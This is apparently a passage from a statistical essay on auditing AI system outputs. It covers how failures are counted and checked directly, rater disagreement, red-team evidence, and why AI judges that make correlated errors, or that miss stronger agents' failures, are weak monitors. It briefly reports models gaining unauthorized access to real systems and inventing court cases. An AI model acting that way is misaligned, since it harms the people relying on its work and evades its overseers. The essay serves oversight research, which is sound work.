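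The objection is correct, but a reviewer can usually judge whether output 4,172 fails without deciding whether it is the same failure as output 4,173, because each output has a number and a beginning and end in the log. David Wiggins gives an example of things we can identify but not count. The Pope's crown is made of crowns. Questions about whether this is the same crown as that one have satisfactory answers, but there is no definite answer to how many crowns the Pope is wearing. AI agents can produce similar records when they start helper agents to do part of a task. If a helper breaks a rule, both its own log and the log of the whole run fail. An auditor can be right about both logs without deciding whether they contain one failure or two.

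Identification does need a more carefully chosen unit when a failure is spread over several outputs. A plan may break a rule even if no single message in it does, so the auditor has to decide which messages belong to the plan before saying that it fails. Recognising a known failure also requires a criterion for what counts as the same failure. Anthropic's wider search found the four incidents again, and the company had to match the records to the earlier cases to know that they weren't new. It could tell without this matching that the model in each record had broken into a real system.

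An auditor can easily remove this ambiguity by announcing in advance that the unit is a run, and that a run fails if the model gains unauthorized access to a real outside system. By that rule, Anthropic's assessment describes seven failures. A fixed cut-off likewise turns "90 to 130" into a single number. On Frege's account, a number is objective once the concept is fixed, so the dependence on units doesn't show that counts are less factual than lists, or that nobody can know them. But a count is incomplete without its unit and cut-off, and two counts are comparable only if the auditors used the same ones. A rise from 100 failures to 115 could come entirely from a slightly looser reading of "seriously misleading".

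Fixing the rules in advance also requires knowing roughly what the records will look like. Wijk and colleagues developed their rules for sorting messages as they went along, because the agents used so many formats of their own. The finished rules left 81,751 entries uncategorised. Most seemed to be file fragments, but some were real messages. The investigators left these out of the totals because rules loose enough to include them might have led to more mistakes.

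## Can one output be shown to fail without looking at the others?

Once an auditor has fixed the unit and the criterion, some failures are easy to check without looking at other outputs. Suppose an AI system writes a proof with the step "n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n". The step is false, because when n is 40 the total is 1,681, or 41 × 41. It makes no difference that the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, or that the system's other proofs are sound.

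An auditor can check many other failures in the same way. A brief may cite a court case that does not exist, a program may crash on an input it was supposed to handle, or a log may show that an agent entered a system its instructions prohibited it from entering. In each case the auditor compares one output with the criterion. If output 4,172 is the brief, the verdict on it is the same whether 100 or 5,000 of the 10,000 outputs fail. Failures like these are therefore the strongest candidates for being identified separately from estimating how many outputs fail.

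### What a direct check needs

A direct check needs a criterion that only real failures meet. Failing a test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the test itself may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model's solution has to pass tests hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a solution that fixed the problem but used another name would fail.

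OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the set's 731 tasks broken, while a panel of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. OpenAI had used models' failures to decide which tasks to examine, but the reviewers could judge each task from its own description and tests.

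The auditor also needs the full record. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tests language models that assess safety notices for pilots. In 51 cases, a reviewer labelled partial reasoning that broke off before any conclusion, then changed 35% of the labels when later labelling the final answers. Sometimes the record has to include material from outside the system. In the 2023 case of the two Manhattan lawyers, the other side questioned the decisions they had cited, and the lawyers produced what they said were copies. Charlotin's entry on the case notes that ChatGPT had written those as well. Only a search of real court records could show that the decisions did not exist.

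Finally, other people should be able to repeat the check on the same record. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of causes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that the software had read the citations from PDF files, joined identifiers to the text that followed them and mistaken fragments of tables for references. None of the 939 citations it flagged matched a reference that İlter later judged to be fabricated. The new audit used the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. İlter archived the database responses and the reason for each verdict so that others can repeat the work. The first audit had labelled some citations "confirmed hallucination"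 using code that was never archived, so nobody can reproduce those labels.

A doubt about a total prompted this correction, but İlter settled the doubtful references by looking for the works they cited. A failed search was not enough, because 19 real works were missing from the databases the software searched. The verdicts are most convincing where İlter identified the real publication behind the fake. One reference credits a method called REPE to Zhang, Chen and Zhao. REPE exists, but six other people published it, under a different title and at a different conference. Nine of the 13 fabrications distort a real publication in this way. Two of those nine carry the real paper's correct identifier, so a program that checked only whether the identifier worked would have passed them. İlter could not trace the other four to anything and calls them only "likely fabricated".

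Direct checks can remove most entries from a list of suspected failures. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, began with 464 suspicious references, checked them by hand, and kept 30, from 14 papers.

A criterion, a full record and a repeatable procedure all concern the output being examined, and an auditor can have all three without knowing the failure rate. However, how far to trust a judge that makes mistakes can depend on how common failures are. A few criteria also refer to other outputs. An auditor needs both answers to show that a chatbot has contradicted itself, and has to time all the responses to find the slowest 1%. But an auditor can identify fabricated citations, broken programs and forbidden actions without such comparisons.

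### Failures that rest on judgment

Harmfulness is often harder to check. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists, who had practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. For each of eight qualities, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses and not from the raters. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about responses to people with ADHD.

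The psychiatrists agreed least about whether the responses made the AI's limits clear. One gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Either standard would be fairly easy to apply, since any reader can see whether the reminder is there. The two psychiatrists could therefore agree about which responses meet each standard and still disagree about which ones fail. They would need to agree on a standard, and knowing how many responses fail would not help them choose one.

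Experts do not always disagree this much. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate how harmful AI responses were, and reports agreement of 0.799 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the same scale, agreement among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists on the severity of potential harm was almost exactly 0. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians on whether a response was desirable. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two reviewers with the full interaction history and a written safety protocol gave the same label to 85% of a representative sample of outputs from agents that operate phones.

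How often people agree on a label also depends on the topic. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares the labels that three people gave for the intent behind a conversation. They were not unanimous on about 43 of every 1,000 conversations about harassment and 301 of every 1,000 about non-violent crime.

A fuller record can settle some disagreements. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether an AI's medical answer met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest varied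 from case to case in ways the researchers could not predict.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly a result of their method, because they measured an answer's quality by how many physicians passed it, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after they corrected for that. Disputed cases like these mainly affect the count of failures, and they can change it a lot. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, two reviewers judged the models' answers to untampered notices, and one rated 0% of them unsafe while the other rated 35% unsafe.

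### What one confirmed failure proves

People may cite a confirmed failure in support of three different claims:

- This output failed.
- The system can fail in this way.
- The system often fails in this way.

If the record is genuine, one failed output proves that the system can fail in that way. The brief in the Manhattan case contained at least six decisions that did not exist, which is enough to show that ChatGPT could invent court cases. The proof covers only the version of the system that produced the output and the conditions at the time. The developer may since have fixed the fault, and an agent that attacks a website during a test with its safeguards switched off may not be able to do so with them on.

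A single failure shows that a system's failure rate isn't zero, but little about how high it is. If a tester tries 520 independent prompts and gets one harmful output, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. When a failure comes to light through a court case or a newspaper, nobody may know how many outputs were sound, and without that number the interval can't be calculated.

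### How one failure bears on the rate

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither. A ratio of 3 multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by three, so even odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A ratio below 1 favours the second hypothesis.

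Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. On the riskier of two hypotheses, the model gives a harmful output to 0.001 of prompts, or one in 1,000. On the safer hypothesis it does so half as often, at a rate of 0.0005. The tester uses 520 prompts, the number in a widely used set called AdvBench. If none of them produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

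0.999<sup>520</sup> / 0.9995<sup>520</sup> ≈ 0.594 / 0.771 ≈ 0.77.

If exactly one does, it is

(520 × 0.001 × 0.999<sup>519</sup>) / (520 × 0.0005 × 0.9995<sup>519</sup>) ≈ 0.309 / 0.201 ≈ 1.54.

Neither result is strong evidence. Someone who starts with even odds would put the probability of the riskier hypothesis at about 44% after a clean result and about 61% after one harmful output. The harmful output is somewhat stronger evidence because it multiplies the odds by 1.54, while the clean result divides them by 1.30.

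The comparison gives a different result at higher failure rates. In this table, the lower rate is always half the higher one, and the tester uses 520 prompts each time.

| Riskier rate | Likelihood ratio, no harmful outputs | Likelihood ratio, one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the riskier rate is about 0.00133. At twice that rate, about 0.00267, one harmful output is no evidence either way, and above that it favours the safer hypothesis. At a rate of 0.01, for example, a tester should expect about five harmful outputs from the riskier model and two or three from the safer one, so a single one fits the safer model better. Both results favour the safer hypothesis at this rate, and Kaur points out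 that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale.

A harmful output is a failure no matter how many prompts the tester tried. But it can make a high failure rate more or less likely, depending on that number and on which rates are being compared.

Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For a clean result, the ceiling is low when failures are rare. To shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the safer hypothesis, a tester needs 458 clean prompts if the riskier rate is 0.01, but 4,602 if it is 0.001 and 46,049 if it is 0.0001. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds once the riskier rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. These figures are for independent prompts from a fixed list, and testers who adapt their prompts need a different calculation.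 Many lists also contain rewordings of the same few requests, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent prompts.

In these examples, one harmful output at most doubles the odds, however rare failures are. That limit comes from the choice of hypotheses. If the safer rate were a tenth of the riskier one, a single harmful output could multiply the odds by almost ten.

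### Whether the system can fail at all

Kaur makes a separate argument about capability, comparing the hypothesis that some way of prompting the model would produce a certain harmful output with the hypothesis that none would. Suppose a tester gets the output and reproduces it, using a procedure that has a probability ε of producing such a finding when the model is incapable. The likelihood ratio in favour of capability is 1/ε, which is 20 if ε is 5% and 100 if it is 1%. If the tester never gets the output, the ratio is about 1 however many prompts they try, because a model that produces the output very rarely would probably have given the same result.

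The 1/ε formula simplifies by assuming that the procedure would certainly succeed with a capable model. If it would succeed only half the time, the ratio is half as large. The claim about clean results also depends on the failure being rare. A model that gave the harmful output to 1% of prompts would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without giving it, so a clean result would be strong evidence against a capability that appears that often. It would be only weak evidence against one that appears once in a million prompts, or only in response to a trick that nobody has tried yet, whereas one well-documented failure would be enough to show that the model has the capability in either case.

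Kaur warns against comparing the 1/ε from this argument with the 0.77 for a clean result, because the first concerns whether the model can fail and the second concerns how often it does. Comparing them would make a single failure look vastly more informative than a clean result.

### If the failure never happens again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one later. Someone might object that a single harmful answer is therefore just bad luck, and that an auditor who can't reproduce it hasn't shown that anything is wrong.

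An auditor who certifies output 4,172 as a failure is making a claim about that recorded output, not about the system's tendency to produce outputs like it. The check has to be repeatable in the sense that other people can examine the same record and reach the same verdict, without making the model produce the output again. If a brief written by a chatbot cites a case that doesn't exist, that citation is still false even if the chatbot gives a correct one on the next attempt.

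Repeating the prompt helps rule out a faulty or altered record, which is one reason Kaur's argument about capability uses a reproduced failure. If the record can be trusted, a single failure shows that the system can fail in this way, even if it never does so again.

An auditor has to run a prompt many times to certify a tendency. In Kaur's example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a problem with four of the prompts. With one of those four, the model went wrong in only about half of its responses. Five clean repeats have only about a 3% chance if a prompt causes a failure half the time, but a 95% chance if it causes a failure 1% of the time. In the 1% case, five clean repeats are hardly a reason to think that the tendency has gone away.

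The auditor should also leave the original failure out of the estimate. If the auditor runs 10,000 prompts once each and picks one because it failed, counting that run would make the prompt seem more prone to failure than it is. One failure in five new runs suggests a failure rate of about 20% for that prompt, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be 5% or 50%. Even a precise estimate would apply only to that prompt, so the auditor would need to test others to learn how often the system fails overall.

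## Does trust in a judge's flag depend on how common failures are?

When an auditor has only a judge's flag to go on, the chance that the flag is a mistake depends on how many sound outputs the judge could have flagged wrongly. But an auditor who confirms that a cited court case doesn't exist knows the citation is false, however many other citations are sound.

### From recall to precision

Multiplying the failure rate by recall gives the share of all outputs that both fail and carry a flag. Multiplying the share of outputs with a flag by precision gives the same number. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* sets out the medical version of this identity, in which precision is called "positive predictive value". Dividing by the share with a flag gives Bayes' theorem:

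precision = (recall × failure rate) / (recall × failure rate + false alarm rate × (1 − failure rate))

For the running example's judge, this is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

Here is the same judge at work on three sets of 10,000 outputs:

| Failure rate | Failures | Failures flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
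| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The number of failures caught falls a hundredfold across the three sets, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most outputs in each set are sound. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so it multiplies the odds that an output fails by 18. At a failure rate of 1%, a flag raises those odds from 1:99 to 18:99. A flag from this judge is more likely right than wrong only if more than one output in 19 fails.

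To certify that output 4,172 fails when the flag is the only evidence, an auditor therefore needs to know something about the failure rate. If the auditor knows only that the rate is between 0.5% and 2%, the probability that the output fails could be anything from 8% to 27%.

The auditor may also be unsure which failure rate to use. Suppose output 4,172 is medical advice, and 10% of the medical answers fail although only 1% of all 10,000 outputs do. Given the judge's flag, the chance that this output is a failure is 67% using the medical rate and 15% using the overall rate. The 67% figure is better because it uses more of what the auditor knows, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for medical answers as for all outputs. But a narrower group contains fewer outputs, which makes its failure rate harder to estimate.

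If the false alarm rate is zero, every flag is right, however common failures are. That is why the direct checks on citations and broken programs didn't need a failure rate. If the false alarm rate is low but not zero, precision still depends on how common failures are. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, the judge's precision would be 90% when 1% of outputs fail, but 47% when 0.1% do.

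### Rechecking the flags

An auditor can estimate precision without the formula by reading some of the flagged outputs. Suppose the auditor draws 100 of the 585 at random and finds that 15 fail. The estimated precision is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 23%. Precision still depends on the failure rate, the recall and the false alarm rate, but the auditor doesn't need to know them. The estimate applies only to the set of outputs the flags came from, so if failures become ten times rarer next month, the auditor has to draw a new sample.

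The sample supports a claim about the list of flags as a whole, but each of the 485 unread flags still has only about a 15% chance of being right. An auditor who wants to certify individual failures therefore has to read them all. At ten minutes per output, the sample takes about 17 hours, all 585 flags take about 98, and the full 10,000 outputs would take nearly 1,700. Reading every flag would still miss the ten failures that the judge didn't flag. When failures are rarer, the auditor also has to read more flags to find each one, from six or seven at a failure rate of 1% to more than 50 at 0.1%.

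Both methods assume that the person rechecking is right. If that person also makes mistakes, the accuracy of the rechecked list again depends on how common failures are. The human reviewers in the earlier example recognised 88 of the 90 flagged failures and wrongly accepted seven of the 495 false alarms, or 1.4%. Their list of confirmed failures was 93% correct, partly because 15% of the outputs they read were failures. If the same reviewers had read the flags from the set where 0.1% of outputs fail, they would have kept about nine real failures and seven false alarms, and about 55% of their list would have been correct.

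Reviewers therefore need a false alarm rate well below the share of flags that are right. That is realistic when they only have to look up a court case, but less so when they have to use judgment. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two experts labelled the same 84 runs by web-browsing agents as successes or failures and agreed on 89.3%. If each run has a correct label, one of them was wrong about each run they disagreed on, so their average error rate was at least 5%. Reviewers may also be more inclined to see a failure if they know that a judge has flagged every output they are reviewing. Mixing in some unflagged outputs, without saying which, would help.

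### A second judge

People are expensive, so an auditor may ask a second model to check the first one's flags. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates and that the two judges' errors are independent. This means that, among sound outputs, the second judge is no more likely to flag the ones that the first judge flagged, and that the same goes for failures. The second judge then flags 81 of the 90 failures on the list and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so the probability that a twice-flagged output fails is

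81 / (81 + 24.75) ≈ 77%.

The second flag multiplies the odds by 18 again, and a third would raise the probability of failure to 98%. Requiring more flags also misses more real failures, with recall at 81% if an output needs two flags and 73% if it needs three. The failure rate still matters, because if it were 0.1%, two flags would give a probability of only 24%.

This calculation assumes that the two judges make errors independently, but they may not. Judges trained on similar text may both flag a news report as a threat because it quotes one. If the second judge always gave the same answer as the first, its flag would add no information and the probability would stay at 15%.

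Asking the same model again comes close to this. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, with ten ratings per answer. They measured how strongly ratings of the same answer were correlated, and converted this into an effective number of independent ratings. With N ratings and a correlation of ρ, that number is

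N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

On a benchmark where half of the answers were correct, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten ratings therefore gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated test-takers would match more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that doesn't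 explain why models from the same company, or with the same architecture, matched more often than other pairs.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. This is a problem for auditors, who would naturally choose the most accurate models as judges. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model under test is likely to miss that model's failures. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers were marked correct when the judge had given them too.

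Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

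Some items are hard for everyone, so even otherwise unrelated judges would make correlated errors. Kohli's panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than a simulated panel of independent judges. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of that gap (13.5% with a finer measure). The panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

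If the two judges' errors in the running example had a correlation of 0.39, both among the sound outputs and among the failures, the second judge would repeat about 42% of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%. Both judges would flag about 85 failures and 209 sound outputs, so the probability that a twice-flagged output fails would be 29% instead of 77%. The correlation between judges looking for harmful outputs could be higher or lower than in Kohli's task, so an auditor would have to measure it.

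A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. On the 84 ratings where Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven sets, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. For a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

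These were the judges' most confident errors, so they aren't typical. Human raters had also disagreed with each other about most of them, and in some of those cases the models' verdicts may have been reasonable even though most raters judged otherwise. Still, an auditor would be least inclined to double-check verdicts this confident. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several causes, including similar training data, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions among the human raters, but say their data can't separate them. The Decider also has a more direct link to the study's OpenAI judge, because its developers trained it partly on labels from a close relative of that judge.

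Panels of judges have done little to improve accuracy in these studies. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models as judges of whether answers were correct, and formed every three-member jury from the best five. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. On two of Kohli's three language tasks, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, and on the third they were practically level. But an auditor may not know in advance which judge is best, and using a panel avoids the risk of picking a bad one.

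### A fixed judge and a changing agent

Developers often use the same judge on each new version of an agent and treat a change in its verdicts as a change in the agent. A September 2026 study by Li tests whether this is safe. Its main part covers 35 public configurations of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, which differ mostly in the underlying model. Each had tried to fix the same 250 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Three fixed judges received each problem and the agent's code change, but not the tests, and classified each code change as solving the problem or not. Li compared their verdicts with the recorded test results.

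Li reports how often each judge accepted failed work. Here, recall is the share of failed work that the judge rejected, and a false alarm is a rejection of work that passed the tests.

| Judge | Median recall | Range of recall across the 35 configurations | Median false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 5% to 92.5% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 10% to 90.5% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60% | 31% to 98% | 22% |

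The judges were worse at catching the failures of better agents. Comparing failed attempts at the same problem, Li found that judges accepted those from the more successful half of the configurations 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The rank correlation between a configuration's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failures averaged 0.82, and it was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands. To test whether this happens because agents persuade judges to accept bad work, Li randomly added the agent's own closing message to what the judge saw. This did not noticeably increase how often the judges accepted failures.

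The tests are not fully reliable, since OpenAI's engineers had found serious flaws in many SWE-bench Verified problems, so the judges may have been right to accept some of the code that failed. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample, which no human had yet checked, and it disputed the test result for 23% of the failed changes that most judges had accepted. The judges' true recall may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows. But GPT-5.5 disputed the results of strong and weak agents about equally often, so bad tests probably don't explain why strong agents' failures were harder to catch.

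An auditor who measured a judge's error rates on one version therefore can't assume that they apply to the next. For 20 pairs of older and newer configurations, Li compared each judge's estimate of the change in success rate with the change measured by the tests. The judges' estimates were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li then corrected the newer configuration's figure using the judge's error rates on the older one, and the average error rose to 19.5 points. The correction made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 cases.

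This happens because the correction divides by the gap between how often the judge accepts good work and how often it accepts failed work. For these judges the median gap was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction magnified any change in their error rates about three to five times. It also magnifies chance variation. In simulations where the judge's error rates on each problem were the same for every agent, the correction still increased the error, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5.2.

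Old precision figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose the AI system in the running example improves until only 0.5% of its outputs fail, and the judge's recall falls from 90% to 60% because the remaining failures are subtler. With the same false alarm rate, the judge now flags 30 failures and about 498 sound outputs, so its precision is under 6%. An auditor who still assumed 15% would expect more than twice as many of the flags to be right. In Li's data, the judges also wrongly flagged less of the stronger agents' good work, and a similar drop in false alarms here would offset some of the loss in precision.

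False alarms can also depend on an agent's habits. Li had judges assess conversations from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which the written policy tells agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in every conversation, and GPT-4o did it much less often. The benchmark's scoring ignores the rule. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. On the retail tasks, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude, although the benchmark's scoring put GPT-4o 9 points below. GPT-6 Sol may well have read the policy correctly, in which case the judge and the benchmark used different criteria for failure.

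A panel helped in one case on τ-bench, where the four judges' errors were partly in opposite directions. When Li counted a conversation as a success only if at least three judges accepted it, the panel's comparison of the two agents was off by 0.5 points on the retail tasks and 2.7 on the airline tasks. On the coding problems, the judges tended to err in the same direction, and a majority vote was no better than the average single judge.

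Some developers monitor a judge by having it regularly re-score a fixed set of old outputs with known labels. This shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether a new agent's failures are harder to recognise, because the set contains none of them. Li recommends getting correct labels for both versions of the agent on the same randomly chosen tasks. An auditor who only needs to know how far to trust the flags can instead recheck a random sample of the flags raised on the new version's outputs.

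### When error rates vary with the failure rate

The table of three failure rates is based on the assumption that the judge's recall and false alarm rate are the same in each set. Medical textbooks often make this assumption about diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both rates as stable "for all intents and purposes", but notes that in practice they may vary with how common a disease is.

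*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) checked this in 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In eight of them, recall, the false-alarm rate or both varied significantly with prevalence. The false-alarm rate tended to be higher where the disease was more common, while recall followed no consistent pattern. Leeflang and colleagues don't think prevalence itself makes a test better or worse. A more likely cause is that places with more disease also have a different mix of patients. A specialist clinic, for example, sees a higher share of sick people than a family doctor does, and its healthy patients may also have more symptoms that look like the disease.

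*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that the false alarm rate in that review rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If the running example's judge behaved like this, its false alarm rate would rise from 5% in the set where 1% of outputs fail to between 5.9% and 9.5% in the set where 10% do. Its precision in the second set would then be between 51% and 63%, rather than 67%. There is no reason to expect AI judges to match the medical figures, but their false alarm rates could also rise with prevalence. A set of outputs from users who are trying to provoke harmful answers will probably contain more failures than ordinary traffic, and also more sound answers that look harmful at first.

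The mix of cases can matter even when prevalence is the same. The article also describes work by Moons and colleagues on an exercise test for heart disease. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but only 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If the chance of disease before the test were 1%, a positive result would raise it to about 15% in the first group and about 4% in the second.

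Researchers often measure a judge's error rates on benchmarks with a far higher share of failures than an auditor is likely to meet. VerifyBench, the source of the half-correct set in Zhang and Martinez's study, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. If 1% of the audited outputs fail, an auditor can combine that rate with the judge's benchmark error rates using Bayes' theorem. This corrects for the rarity of failures, but not for any differences between the benchmark and the audited outputs in how hard failures are to spot or how suspicious sound outputs look.

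## Can a list of failures be certified without estimating their total?

The same judge's flags can be mostly right in one set of outputs and mostly wrong in another, depending on how common failures are. An auditor can address this by using the scores in the whole set to choose the cutoff for a flag. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that does this and limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong entries in a list of claimed failures, without estimating how many failures there are.

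### A p-value for one output

Suppose the judge gives each output a score instead of a simple flag, with higher scores for outputs that look more like failures. The auditor also has n reference outputs that are known to be sound. A *p-value* measures how unusual an output's score would be if that output were sound too. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study one that comes from simple counting, called a *conformal p-value*:

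p = (1 + number of reference outputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If there are 999 reference outputs and 11 of them score at least as high as output 4,172, its p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. A sound output of the same kind as the references is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1.2% chance of a p-value this low. That makes the p-values valid however bad the judge is. If the judge scored at random, though, failures would get low p-values no more often than sound outputs do.

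In the running example, about 119 of the 9,900 sound outputs would have a p-value of 0.012 or less, which is more than the number of failures. A p-value of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean the output has a 1.2% chance of being sound.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

To turn m p-values into a list, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, α, before seeing the results.
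2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the kth smallest p-value with the limit αk/m.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and list the outputs with the k smallest p-values.

With ten outputs and an α of 10%, the limit rises by 0.01 at each rank.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
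| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |

The largest k whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the auditor lists the first five outputs. The earlier p-values don't have to be within their own limits. If the first five p-values had all been 0.03, the first two would have exceeded their limits, but the auditor would still have listed all five outputs.

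The older Bonferroni correction is stricter. It keeps the chance of even one wrong entry below 10% by requiring each listed output to have a p-value of at most α/m, which is 0.01 here. Only the first two outputs pass.

### Why the total isn't needed

If an auditor lists every output with a p-value of at most t, the expected number of sound outputs on the list is at most m × t, because at most m outputs are sound. In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 lets in at most 0.5 sound outputs on average, which is a tenth of the five entries. The length of the list, which the auditor can see, already reflects how common failures are. Fewer failures produce fewer low p-values, so the procedure sets a stricter cutoff.

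The judge in the running example flags 5% of sound outputs. If all 10,000 outputs were sound, it would raise 500 false alarms, which is 85% of the 585 flags it actually raised. The true share of wrong flags is also 85%, to the nearest percent. An auditor who knew only the false alarm rate and the number of flags could therefore have seen that the flags were no good as a list of failures.

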